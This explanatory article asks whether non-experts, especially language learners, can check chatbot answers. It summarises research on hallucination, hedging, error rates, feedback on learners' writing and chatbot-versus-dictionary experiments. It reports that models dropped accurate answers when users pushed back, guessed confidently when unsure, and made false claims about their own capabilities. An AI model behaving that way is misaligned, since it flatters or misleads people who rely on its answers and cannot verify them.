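# Can non-experts check what chatbots tell them? Reference use, language learning and the role of expertise

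## What does it mean to check a chatbot's answer?

Suppose a learner of French finds the sentence *il m'a posé un lapin* in a novel and asks a chatbot what it means. The literal translation is "he put down a rabbit for me". The chatbot replies that the phrase means "he played a trick on me", but it actually means "he stood me up". The learner doesn't know the phrase, and the chatbot's answer is in good English and fits the story well enough, so nothing on the screen gives them a reason to look further.

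People who use chatbots to look up facts, words or explanations are usually badly placed to judge the answers, because they look up what they do not know. Checking an answer means finding out whether it is correct, either from one's own knowledge or from evidence independent of the chatbot. A subject expert has tested knowledge of the field or language that the answer concerns. A non-expert, or novice, lacks the knowledge to judge the answer unaided. A cardiologist who is learning Portuguese is an expert on questions about the heart but a novice on questions about Portuguese. An engineer who builds chatbots may also be a novice in Portuguese.

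Many people are in the learner's position. About four in ten US adults use chatbots to search for information, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people in February 2026. One in five messages sent to ChatGPT from personal accounts is now a request for information, according to *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026). That fifth leaves out much of the studying and translating, because OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, counts translation as writing and tutoring as practical guidance. Practical guidance made up 28.1% of requests in September 2026, according to *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI's sample also covers only accounts with a declared age of 18 or over, so it excludes most school pupils.

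### Why wrong answers look like right ones

A chatbot runs on a language model, a statistical system that its developers fit to a very large body of text so that it produces likely continuations. It produces true and false sentences by the same procedure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations, the false or invented statements that a model presents as fact, to two stages of training. In the first stage, the model learns patterns in text, but some facts follow no pattern. A person's name, for example, does not predict their birthday. The paper's analysis predicts that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong at the end of this stage.

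Developers then refine the model, judging it largely by tests that award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that scoring, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, so refinement favours guessing over admitting ignorance. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

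More recent measurements show that a chatbot's wording reveals little about whether its answer is right. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models hedged, with "probably" or a similar sign of doubt, in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. A reader who relied on hedges to spot errors would therefore miss 75.3% of them. The models did worse on questions that left out necessary context, as a learner's question about a phrase easily can. When they answered such questions without asking for clarification, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, and they first stated their assumptions or pointed out what was missing in only 27 of 471 answers.

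A chatbot's firm wording is a poor guide even to whether it would give the same answer again. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a score that compares how decisively a model words a claim with how consistently it repeats that claim over many attempts. A score of 1 means the two match perfectly, and leading models typically reach 0.5 to 0.7.

A silent failure is a wrong or inadequate answer that gives the reader no sign that anything is wrong. The rabbit is one example. An omission can be another, and it is harder to notice because there is no false sentence to find. *VArify* (2026), which describes a checking tool for food scientists, acknowledges that when a relevant fact is unfamiliar to the user and the system has not retrieved it either, nothing on the screen shows that it is missing.

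Dictionaries and encyclopedias contain mistakes too. Webster's New International Dictionary of 1934 listed "dord", a word that does not exist, as a term for density. An editor noticed the entry in 1939, and the publisher removed it from later printings. Edited reference works can be corrected this way because named editors are responsible for the text, and every reader of an edition sees the same entry. Any reader can report a mistake, and the correction then reaches everyone who consults the next version. A chatbot writes a new reply each time, and no editor reads it first. Two learners who ask about the same idiom may get different meanings, and if one objects, the other never hears of it. Even the learner who objected may see the mistake again. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), a study of how people check chatbots in everyday use, some participants wished that their corrections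 would last from one conversation to the next.

Someone who trusts a good dictionary relies on checking that other people have already done. With a chatbot, the reader has to do much of that checking. Many chatbots can now search the web and quote edited pages, which leaves the reader less to check, but they still generate the summary around the quotation.

### Four ways of checking

The quickest way to check an answer is to recognize whether it is right. A reader who knows the idiom can tell that "played a trick on me" is wrong without looking it up. This requires the knowledge the learner was asking for, although partial knowledge sometimes helps a lot. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) distinguishes false claims that are easy to catch, because they break the rules of arithmetic or contradict well-known facts, from those that take essentially the same expertise to detect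 as to answer correctly. Errors about the meaning of an idiom are of the second kind.

The design of a chart also seems to affect how much people trust it. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), novices made charts with ChatGPT and rated their confidence in the results at 3.73 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 3.93. Several attributed their trust to how clear the charts looked, even when the charts had design flaws they had not recognised.

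A learner who reads carefully can find inconsistencies within an answer without knowing any French. If the chatbot explains the phrase as playing a trick but gives an example in which a woman waits alone in a café for an hour, the learner can see that the explanation and the example do not match. However, this check exposes only errors that contradict something else in the reply, so a wrong meaning with a matching example would pass. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), the instructions for sorting wrong answers count an answer as consistent if it does not contradict itself, even if it contains wrong assumptions, missing cases or wrong mathematics.

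Consulting an independent source can settle the matter, but the learner has to know which dictionary to trust, guess whether it lists the idiom under *poser* or *lapin*, understand the entry, and think one line of a novel worth the effort. Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure is not an independent check. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured six models' confidence in answers to multiple-choice questions. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher, depending on how it was measured, when an answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply than when the identical answer came from the user. The models were freely downloadable ones from 2024 and 2025 (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3), so the size of the effect may not carry over to the leading chatbots of late 2026.

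A second chatbot is useful for checking the first only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* formally separates out the errors that all the checkers share, which adding more checkers of the same kind cannot remove. As a hypothetical example, if 10% of answers are wrong and the chatbots share 30% of those errors, then 3% of answers stay wrong and unchallenged however many chatbots the learner consults. Reducing that 3% requires a different kind of evidence, such as a printed dictionary or a French speaker.

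Finally, the user can try the answer out. They can check whether a spreadsheet formula gives the expected total, or use a new phrase in a message to a French friend. The user must be able to observe and interpret the outcome, and a failure must do little harm, which rules out testing the dose of a medicine. The test also depends on honest feedback. If a learner writes *je t'ai posé un lapin* after a harmless joke, the friend may ask what they mean, or may politely let it pass, in which case the learner will seem to have used the phrase correctly.

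People have to choose to make these checks. In *Verification Without Distrust*, 68.0% of participants said they always verified factual content, and 51.6% said they always verified numbers. People seem to check less while they are working on a task. *Vibe Visualizing* observed only three attempts to verify the data across all its sessions. The two studies involved different tasks, and one relied on self-reports while the other relied on observation, so the figures do not contradict each other outright. Still, people's reports of their own checking should be treated with some caution.

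Deciding to check and checking well also appear to be separate abilities. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) followed people as they searched for information with a chatbot. Knowledge of how chatbots work did not predict whether they checked an answer, but when the chatbot was wrong, people with more of this knowledge tended to give more accurate final answers. The paper suggests that such knowledge helps people weigh what they find once they are checking.

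### How many errors get through

Three rates describe the chatbot's accuracy and the user's skill at checking it. The error rate, *e*, is the share of the chatbot's answers that are wrong. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of wrong answers that the user recognises as wrong. The false alarm rate, *f*, is the share of correct answers that the user rejects as wrong. Over-reliance means accepting or acting on AI output when it is wrong. If the user accepts every answer they do not reject, they over-rely on a share 1 − *d* of the wrong answers.

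Of all answers, then, a share *e*(1 − *d*) is wrong and accepted, and a share (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) is right and accepted. Dividing the first quantity by the sum of both gives the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

The table applies the formula to 1,000 answers. All its figures are invented, and the user wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers throughout.

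| Error rate (e) | Detection rate (d) | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 85 | 855 | 9.0% |
| 10% | 60% | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |
| 2% | 15% | 17 | 931 | 1.8% |
| 2% | 60% | 8 | 931 | 0.9% |

With the weaker system, a user who catches 15% of errors is hardly better off than one who accepts everything. Catching 60% would leave about half as many errors, but switching to the better system would help this user more. To get down to 1.8% with the weaker system, they would have to catch about 84% of its errors. On the better system, going from catching 15% to 60% still cuts the remaining errors by about half.

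If a chatbot gets a share *e* of its answers wrong, and a user rejects a share *d* of the wrong answers and *f* of the right ones, the odds that an accepted answer is wrong are *e*/(1 − *e*) multiplied by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*). The first factor depends on the chatbot and the second on the user, and reducing either one reduces the odds in proportion. Doubt lowers the odds only if the user rejects wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. Someone who rejects one answer in five at random has *d* and *f* both equal to 20%, so the second factor is 1 and the answers they keep are wrong as often as the answers they started with.

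The detection rate, *d*, depends partly on how often a person checks answers. Someone whose checks would expose 60% of errors, but who checks only one wrong answer in four, has a detection rate of 15%, the same as the weaker user in the table.

The formula also shows how much the hedges in *Wrong with Confidence* could help a reader. A reader who rejected every hedged answer and accepted the rest would have a detection rate of 24.7% and a false-alarm rate of 11.1%. The study's figures imply that about 44% of all the answers were wrong, and the share would fall to 40.2% among those the reader accepted.

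False alarms are also a problem, and a bigger one as systems improve. At an error rate of 10%, the weaker user in the table rejects 60 of 1,000 answers, 45 of which are right. At 2%, they reject 52, of which 49 are right. A learner whose suspicions are wrong that often might reasonably stop doubting the answers, which would lower *d* further.

Checking could also become less useful because the remaining errors are harder to catch. The calculation holds the detection rate, *d*, steady while the error rate, *e*, drops, but a better model may mainly avoid the mistakes that a novice could have caught, such as arithmetic errors, and still make the ones that take an expert to catch. If the weaker user's detection rate fell from 15% to 5% on the better system, it would equal their false-alarm rate. Then 2% of the answers they accepted would be wrong, the same as the system's own error rate, so their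 checking would have contributed nothing.

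## How often are chatbot answers to factual and language questions wrong?

How often a chatbot is wrong depends mostly on the question. The leading models of late 2026 rarely make mistakes about well-documented facts or basic grammar. They still give many wrong answers about obscure facts, and some models give several times as many as others because they more often guess instead of declining to answer.

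### Facts from memory

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 questions covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Each question has a short, exact answer that only an expert would be likely to know, and the models have to answer without searching the web. They are told to answer only if they are confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one.

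A separate model then grades the answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The grader marks "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct because it is accurate but not precise enough, and "28.0" as incorrect. If the model being tested replies that it isn't certain and would need to check a source, the grader records the question as not attempted.

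The test produces several scores, which are easy to confuse. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so declining to answer does not lower it. The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers as a share of all the questions the model did not get right, including those it declined. A model that gets 90 out of 100 questions right, gets five wrong and declines five has a hallucination rate of 50%, although only 5% of its replies are wrong.

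In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, released a harder version without the questions that had become too easy. According to its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46, so it gets 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which imply that it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong.

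The table compares these two models with earlier ones. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores, and rows may not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding. The scores from 2025 and April 2026 come from the older, easier version of the test.

| Date | Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% |
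| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Autumn 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Autumn 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |

According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model in April but still got more than a third of the questions wrong. Models have improved quickly since then. Of the two autumn models, Fable 5.1 gives more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but almost five times as many wrong ones. Excluding partly right answers, about 24% of Fable's answers are wrong, compared with 7% of Carbon's. An expert who can throw out the bad answers might prefer Fable. Someone who has to take the answers on trust would usually be better off with Carbon, though they would have to look up about a third of the questions elsewhere.

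Caution can also reduce the number of correct answers. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its net score is outside the top three, so it must get fewer than half of the questions right.

Jackson and colleagues tested their questions on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. Most people ask easier questions, so the test overstates how often a typical user will get a wrong answer. Where the subject is well documented, models now outscore specialists. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. On the wider set it comes from, experts with doctorates score 65% and skilled non-experts score 34% even with web access, according to Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a GPQA Diamond score of 96.0% for Astra and at least 92.6% for five other models.

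The same model can score differently depending on the questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives Claude Mythos 5.1 a net score of 0.57, or 57 on the scale used above, on the public questions from the older version of AA-Omniscience. Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards, scores 46 on the newer version. Most of that gap probably comes from the removal of easy questions.

### Facts from the web

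Searching the web before answering helps most with the rare facts that a model is least likely to have learned. BrowseComp tests models with web access on facts that are deliberately hard to find online. OpenAI reports scores of 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, which means Astra failed on about one question in 12. These scores are much higher than the accuracy figures for AA-Omniscience, but the questions differ, so the gap does not measure the effect of searching alone.

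Ordinary conversations are a better guide to what users experience. A 2025 chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, covers real ChatGPT requests that the models could use the web to answer. In the chart, the share of incorrect claims was 4.5% for GPT-5's reasoning version, 9.6% for its faster version and 12.9% for the older GPT-4o. The share of replies with at least one major error was 4.8%, 11.6% and 20.6%, respectively. On both measures, the faster version of GPT-5 had more than twice the error rate of the reasoning version.

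Later figures are lower. Aigazine's summary of OpenAI's report on GPT-5.2 says that 0.8% of claims were wrong and 5.8% of replies had at least one major error, on prompts designed to resemble real conversations. The second figure is larger because each reply contains many claims. The same summary gives the reasoning version of GPT-5 an error rate of 1.1% of claims, about a quarter of the 4.5% in the earlier chart. The two tests evidently differ, so the drop from 4.5% to 0.8% is not a measure of model improvement alone.

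OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra by replaying conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model made substantially fewer errors on these conversations than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that error rates in this test are much higher than in normal use. The test also has a limitation that matters for non-experts, because users can only report errors they notice and the test therefore largely leaves out the rest. A model could improve a great deal on reported errors but much less on unnoticed ones.

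OpenAI also published "hallucination" rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol, but these probably measure false claims that the models make about their own capabilities, not factual errors in general. The rates appear among the alignment results, and the announcement describes a test of such claims on which Astra did three times better than Sol, which matches the ratio between the two rates. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI changed Astra's rate from 4.2% to 2% on the day of release and later changed it back. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that OpenAI's documentation does not give the number of test items.

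Models do worse when a question calls for analysis of evidence than when it has a short answer. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) reports that accuracy fell to 33.8% on climate policy analysis in research backed by UNESCO and University College London. All 15 models also abandoned accurate answers when users pushed back, so a learner who tests a correct answer by objecting to it may cause the chatbot to change it.

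### Feedback on learners' writing

Language learners often paste their own writing into a chatbot and ask what is wrong with it. Teachers call this kind of reply corrective feedback. In *Comparing AI and human feedback at higher education*, Cengiz and Yigitoglu Aptoula (2025) studied 117 English paragraphs and essays by 56 Turkish students at a university in Istanbul. The students were 18 and ranged from beginner to lower-intermediate (A1 to B1 on the European scale). ChatGPT-4o, released in 2024, made 1,986 comments on their texts.

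Of these comments, 1,750 (88.11%) were correct and suited to the student's level. Another 126 (6.35%) were wrong because ChatGPT either marked correct English as a mistake or gave bad advice about a real mistake. The remaining 110 (5.54%) were correct but unnecessary, either because they were too advanced for the student or because they were not worth acting on. This last category depended on the teachers' own preferences, so other teachers might have classified some comments differently.

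Each text received 17 comments on average, so at an error rate of 6.35% a student would get about one wrong comment per text. The setting also favoured ChatGPT, because the researchers' prompt described the class and the task and included a sample text with sample feedback. A student who types "correct this" gives the model much less context.

The researchers also compared ChatGPT's correct comments with those that three teachers had made on the same texts. ChatGPT matched 56% of the teachers' comments overall. It picked up every capitalisation error that the teachers had marked, 85% of the spelling errors and 84% of the errors in subject-verb agreement, but 38% of the errors in word choice and 35% of those in pronouns. A reader can correct *she go* with a grammar rule, but recognising a wrong word, or a *he* that refers to the wrong person, requires working out what the student meant.

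Some results do not fit this division neatly. Punctuation has rules, but ChatGPT matched only 36% of the teachers' comments on it, perhaps because many commas are a matter of taste. It matched 82% of the comments on idiomatic usage, which one might expect to be difficult. Finding a learner's broken idiom, such as "make a photo" for "take a photo", may be easier than explaining what an idiom like *poser un lapin* means, because the broken idiom is visible on the page.

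These percentages measure how often ChatGPT and the teachers commented on the same thing, not how often ChatGPT was right. ChatGPT also made 858 correct comments about problems that the teachers had not marked. The comparison is still useful because it shows problems that ChatGPT missed. A student who gets 17 comments, nearly all of them sensible, has no way to tell that the chatbot has overlooked a badly chosen word.

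The studies of Chinese and Spanish used older models. Yang and Chen (2025), in *ChatGPT and L2 Chinese writing*, gave 153 faulty Chinese sentences from a textbook to ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4.0, and three experienced teachers judged the results. Both versions produced grammatical, fluent corrections, but version 4.0's explanations of the mistakes were more accurate, more detailed and easier to understand. The version mattered more than whether the prompt was in Chinese or English.

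The finding about explanations matters to learners, who want to know why a sentence was wrong so that they can write the next one correctly. The older version would have given them equally fluent corrections but less reliable explanations, and they could easily have trusted the explanations because the corrections were good.

The results for Spanish were worse. Miller De Rutté and Correa (2026), in *Evaluating GPT-generated feedback for beginning-level Spanish writing*, tested feedback on ten-sentence descriptions of a mural written by beginners at a US university. They first tried ChatGPT-3.5, whose feedback sometimes included changes to the tense or vocabulary of sentences that were already correct. They did not count these errors, but found them so frequent that they considered it unethical to show students the feedback. They then built a customized version on the same model and revised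 it repeatedly, but its feedback was still often vague, incomplete or inaccurate, and identical copies behaved inconsistently.

Miller De Rutté and Correa also cite a 2024 study by Huete-García and Tarp in which ChatGPT described a point of Spanish grammar correctly but illustrated it with wrong or nonsensical examples. A careful beginner might notice such a mismatch, but a needless correction is much harder to catch, especially where usage varies. If a student writes *computadora*, the usual Latin American word for a computer, and a chatbot changes it to *ordenador*, the word used in Spain, the student will probably conclude that the first word was a mistake. Any good dictionary lists both words, but the student would have to doubt the correction before checking it, and it looks like all the others.

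The Spanish study appeared in 2026 but describes a model from 2022, and even GPT-4o is more than two years old. Current models almost certainly make fewer of these mistakes. The differences between types of error may last longer because, even for a better model, the text alone doesn't always show what a student meant.

### Differences between languages

Leading models now do well on exam questions in dozens of languages. Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model scored 93.2% on Global MMLU, a set of school and university questions translated into 42 languages. It also scored 92.9% on MILU, a test in the languages of India, and 90.5% on INCLUDE, which uses questions from local exams in 44 languages.

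These tests are easier than a typical conversation in one respect, because they are multiple choice. With four options, random guessing gets about a quarter of the answers right. The scores are also averages, so strong results in German and Spanish can hide weak ones in languages with less training text. Anthropic acknowledges that the quality of its models' output varies by language.

The exam scores also don't show how well a model can use facts it learned in one language to answer questions in another. Unlike a person who speaks both languages, a model that learned a fact from a Japanese text may fail to produce it when asked in Indonesian.

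Kalai and colleagues link errors to facts that appear only once in the training text, which may explain why chatbots make more errors in smaller languages. The less text there is in a language, the more of its words and expressions will appear in the training text only once or never. An idiom that appears in thousands of French novels and web pages may have a Breton equivalent that appears in only a handful.

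None of these tests measures knowledge *about* a language. A model could answer a history question correctly in Breton and still give the wrong meaning for a Breton proverb. People who use chatbots to study a small language are relying on them where the chatbots are probably weakest and researchers have tested them least. These learners also tend to have fewer dictionaries and grammars to check the answers against.

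### Declining, guessing and errors that are hard to see

*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared older and newer models from three families, GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM, on tasks that included addition, anagrams, geography and science. The newest model was GPT-4, from 2023. The newer models gave more correct answers but also gave wrong answers to many questions that the older ones had avoided, either by declining to answer or by producing nothing usable.

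The researchers then asked people to judge the answers. Participants accepted roughly 10% to 40% of the wrong answers as correct, depending on the task and its difficulty. Readers who get an evasive or garbled reply at least know they still need an answer, but they lose that signal when a newer model gives a plausible wrong answer instead.

Developers have since changed how they score models, at least in part. Under the scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticised, a guess could gain points but never lose them. AA-Omniscience subtracts a point for each wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* therefore has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, so answering raises its expected score only when *p* is above one half. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it must be to answer and setting the penalty to match. If the required confidence is *t*,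 a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so the penalty at 90% confidence is nine points. Developers can also use this rule as the reward in training, to teach the model to decline when it would probably be wrong.

A learner who can't check the answers might well want a penalty of more than one point per wrong answer. With a three-point penalty, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 45 and Claude Fable 5.1 would score 2, based on the autumn 2026 results. Fable might decline to answer more often if its instructions mentioned the higher penalty, but most chatbot users don't give such instructions.

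Gemini 4 shows that a developer can now build a model that answers many questions correctly and usually declines when it would otherwise be wrong. Other recent models decline less often than their predecessors. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, answers more questions correctly than Opus 4.8 but also answers more often when it is uncertain, and its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience rose by 14 percentage points to 50%, according to The Decoder. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Mythos 5.1 declines less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. The pattern that Zhou and colleagues described has therefore weakened in some model families and persists in others.

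As errors become rarer, the remaining ones can become harder to spot, because the obvious mistakes tend to disappear first. A reader who does not know the heating value of coal coke will find "28.0" as convincing as "24.8".

When errors are rare, people also have fewer chances to learn that a system makes mistakes. Suppose a user recognises 15% of the wrong answers they receive. If 10% of answers are wrong, the user has a 78% chance of noticing at least one error in 100 answers. If only 1% are wrong, the chance drops to 14%.

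## Do learners get better results from a chatbot or from a dictionary?

Advanced learners of English usually get more right answers with a chatbot than with an English-only learner's dictionary, especially when writing. When they only need to understand a phrase, a good bilingual dictionary does about as well as a chatbot. It is less clear which tool helps them remember what they looked up.

The evidence comes from experiments in which students looked words up and researchers marked their answers. Students lost points whether they copied a wrong translation from ChatGPT or misread a correct dictionary entry, so the marks reflect both errors in the source and errors in using it. This is fairer than comparing a chatbot's error rate with a dictionary's, because many people still get the wrong answer from a dictionary that has no mistakes.

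### Scores and speed

In November 2023, Ptasznik, Wolfer and Lew compared ChatGPT-3.5 with the online Longman Dictionary of Contemporary English, which explains English words in simple English. They tested 223 Polish university students of English at upper-intermediate to advanced level (B2 to C1). In the understanding test, the students translated 20 rare nouns, such as *sycophant* and *boondoggle*, from English sentences into Polish. In the writing test, they translated 20 Polish sentences into English using verbs the researchers supplied, in patterns such as *play up to somebody*. Chen (2025), in *A Comparative Study on the Effectiveness of AI Chatbots and Dictionary Apps*, reports that the ChatGPT group averaged 87% for understanding and 81% for writing, compared with 73% and 53% for the dictionary group.

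Students completed writing items faster with ChatGPT, taking a median of 34 seconds per item against 52 with the dictionary, but both groups took 20 seconds per item for understanding. The students timed themselves, and they used ChatGPT on desktop computers but the dictionary on their phones, so the devices may explain some of the difference. The researchers also assigned the tools to whole classes rather than to individual students.

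In early 2024 the same team ran a second experiment, reported in *The effectiveness of ChatGPT as a lexical tool for English* (Lew, Ptasznik and Wolfer, 2024). They randomly assigned 166 students to ChatGPT-3.5, Longman or Diki.pl, a free Polish–English dictionary. The students had to understand 20 uncommon phrasal verbs and produce 20 others. For the production task, they saw a Polish sentence and the English verb and had to supply the particle, such as the *off* in *carry off*. The researchers counted how often students used the expected phrasal verb and how often their English had the right meaning, whatever words they chose.

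The table gives the average scores from these two experiments and from Chen's, which used the Chinese chatbot Kimi and a bilingual dictionary app.

| Participants | Task | Chatbot | Bilingual dictionary | Longman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 223 Polish students | Understanding rare nouns | 87% | – | 73% |
| 223 Polish students | Writing with difficult verbs | 81% | – | 53% |
| 166 Polish students | Understanding phrasal verbs | 71% | 85% | 67% |
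| 166 Polish students | Writing the expected phrasal verb | 84% | 67% | 40% |
| 166 Polish students | Writing the right meaning in any words | 97% | 81% | 69% |
| 66 Chinese students | Understanding words | 100% | 97% | – |
| 66 Chinese students | Completing word pairs | 87% | 79% | – |

Learners scored 14 points higher on understanding phrasal verbs with the bilingual dictionary than with ChatGPT, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nearly all ChatGPT users understood eight of the 20 phrases, but very few understood some of the others. With so few phrases and such varied results, the gap could have come from the researchers' choice of phrases.

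Some of the wrong answers came from ChatGPT. Lew and colleagues found quite a few mistranslations in the students' answers and later got the same errors from ChatGPT, even from the paid version with GPT-4. The students handed in these translations even though they were native speakers of Polish with good English and had the original sentence in front of them.

ChatGPT's lead over Longman is probably due partly to the language of the explanations. Longman users had to understand an English definition and then think of a Polish equivalent, while ChatGPT could give them the Polish directly. Diki.pl could do this too, and ChatGPT had no lead over it in understanding.

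In writing, students who used ChatGPT did better than those who used either dictionary. First-year students with ChatGPT even produced more of the expected phrasal verbs than third-year students with Longman. Dictionaries are organized by word, so writers have to know roughly which word they want before they can look it up. The ChatGPT group could use it however they liked, including by pasting in the whole Polish sentence and asking for a translation. The scores therefore show that ChatGPT helps students hand in a correct sentence, but not whether they could write the next one alone.

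The scores for meaning are probably a little generous. GPT-4 graded the 1,639 different answers, and two of the researchers graded a sample of 164 to check its grading. GPT-4 passed 16 of the 68 answers that both researchers failed, but failed only four of the 77 that both passed. The order of the three tools is still likely to be right, because counting the expected phrasal verbs, which did not rely on GPT-4's judgement, gave the same order.

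Chen found smaller differences. The 66 students, all English majors at a Chinese university, looked up ten words and completed ten collocations, which are pairs of words that conventionally go together, such as *lift a ban*. Those using the chatbot, Kimi, scored three points higher on the words and eight points higher on the collocations. Both differences were statistically significant, but both groups understood nearly everything. None of the students had used the dictionary app before. Most were also new to Kimi, but 61% of its users regularly studied English with other chatbots, which may have given them an advantage.

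### Finding the right meaning

One of Chen's test sentences was "They face a torrid time in tonight's game", which means that the team will have a hard time. Students with the dictionary app had to find *torrid*, read through its senses and decide which one fitted. Three of the 33 dictionary users chose the third sense, "passionate", instead of the fourth, "difficult, hard to endure". The mistake was reasonable, since players and fans can be passionate about a game.

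A student with a chatbot can paste in the sentence and ask what *torrid* means there. The chatbot then chooses the sense, so the student skips the step where the three dictionary users went wrong. All 33 Kimi users got this word right.

Dictionary users often miss the right meaning because they don't read far enough into an entry. Frankenberg-Garcia (2025), in *Contrasting a new AI-powered dictionary designed for on-screen reading with electronic dictionaries*, cites a 2013 eye-tracking study in which users normally looked at only the first one or two senses. Frankenberg-Garcia looked up 39 words and phrases from an online article. *At first glance* was the 11th item under *glance* in the Oxford Dictionary of English on Apple computers and the 20th in Merriam-Webster, so someone who stopped at the second sense would have missed it. But most of the lookups were much easier, and in the Oxford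 dictionary the right meaning usually came first.

The chatbot's short answer is a disadvantage when it is wrong, because the student sees no alternative unless they ask for one. A student who wrongly picks "passionate" from the dictionary still has "difficult" one line below, and may go back to it if the rest of the article is about a team expecting to lose.

Much of the chatbot's advantage may depend on giving it the sentence in which the word appears. In a 2024 experiment by Rees and Lew, 43 students took a multiple-choice test of difficult words in a reading task. One group had definitions from the Macmillan English Dictionary, another had definitions from an OpenAI model that was asked to explain each word without its sentence, and a third had no definitions. According to Chen, the Macmillan group did better than the group without definitions, but the AI group did not differ significantly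 from either. With about 14 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the AI definitions, so it does not show that they were useless.

Longer explanations also take longer to read. *A Textbook or ChatGPT* (2024) tested novice programmers on ten basic terms after some read explanations from a Spanish textbook on Python and others read explanations by ChatGPT-3.5. The ChatGPT group scored higher, but the textbook group read theirs faster, and several participants felt overwhelmed by how much ChatGPT had written.

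Learners can also turn a correct reply into a wrong answer. When Chen's students needed the English for pushing in ahead of other people, Kimi offered *cut in line* and *jump the queue*, with explanations and examples. Nine of the 33 students combined them into *cut the queue*, which Chen marked as wrong. All the dictionary users wrote *jump the queue*. Another 11 Kimi users wrote *quit a habit* instead of *break a habit*, apparently because they felt sure enough not to ask it.

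The dictionary users made similar mistakes with other phrases. Eight wrote *invoice a cheque* instead of *write a cheque*, and eight wrote *teethe another tooth* instead of *cut another tooth*. The app contained *cut a tooth*, but in a separate bank of example sentences that some students had trouble finding. Two-thirds of the dictionary users reported difficulties with the app, while a third of the Kimi users were unsure how to word their questions.

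### Remembering the answer

A week after the lookup tasks, Chen gave the students a surprise test without any tools. The two groups remembered word meanings about equally well, with averages of 7.7 out of ten for Kimi and 7.6 for the dictionary. For collocations, the Kimi group averaged 6.2 and the dictionary group 3.6. The Kimi group had kept 70.7% of its original scores and the dictionary group 45.4%. Chen suggests that conversation with the chatbot engaged students more and so helped them remember, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

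In *The Role of Chatbots, Google and Online Dictionaries in Meaning Comprehension*, Dziemianko had 128 upper-intermediate learners explain 25 English words with help from ChatGPT-3.5, Microsoft Copilot, Google's English dictionary, or one of two English-only learner's dictionaries, Longman or COBUILD. ChatGPT and COBUILD helped learners most in understanding the words and remembering them immediately afterwards, while Longman and Google helped least. In a later test, however, learners remembered the most from the two learner's dictionaries.

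Effort might explain why Longman improved its position. Lew and colleagues point out that people seem to remember words better when they had to concentrate on them, and that asking a chatbot may take less concentration than using a dictionary. But effort cannot be the whole explanation, because COBUILD did well on all three measures. How an entry explains a word presumably matters too.

Chen and Dziemianko disagree less than they appear to. Chen found that Kimi had a large advantage over the dictionary for collocations but tied with it for meanings, which were all that Dziemianko tested. Chen also used a bilingual dictionary, while Dziemianko's were all in English. A more accurate chatbot would not necessarily change either result, because learners can forget a correct explanation as easily as a slightly flawed one.

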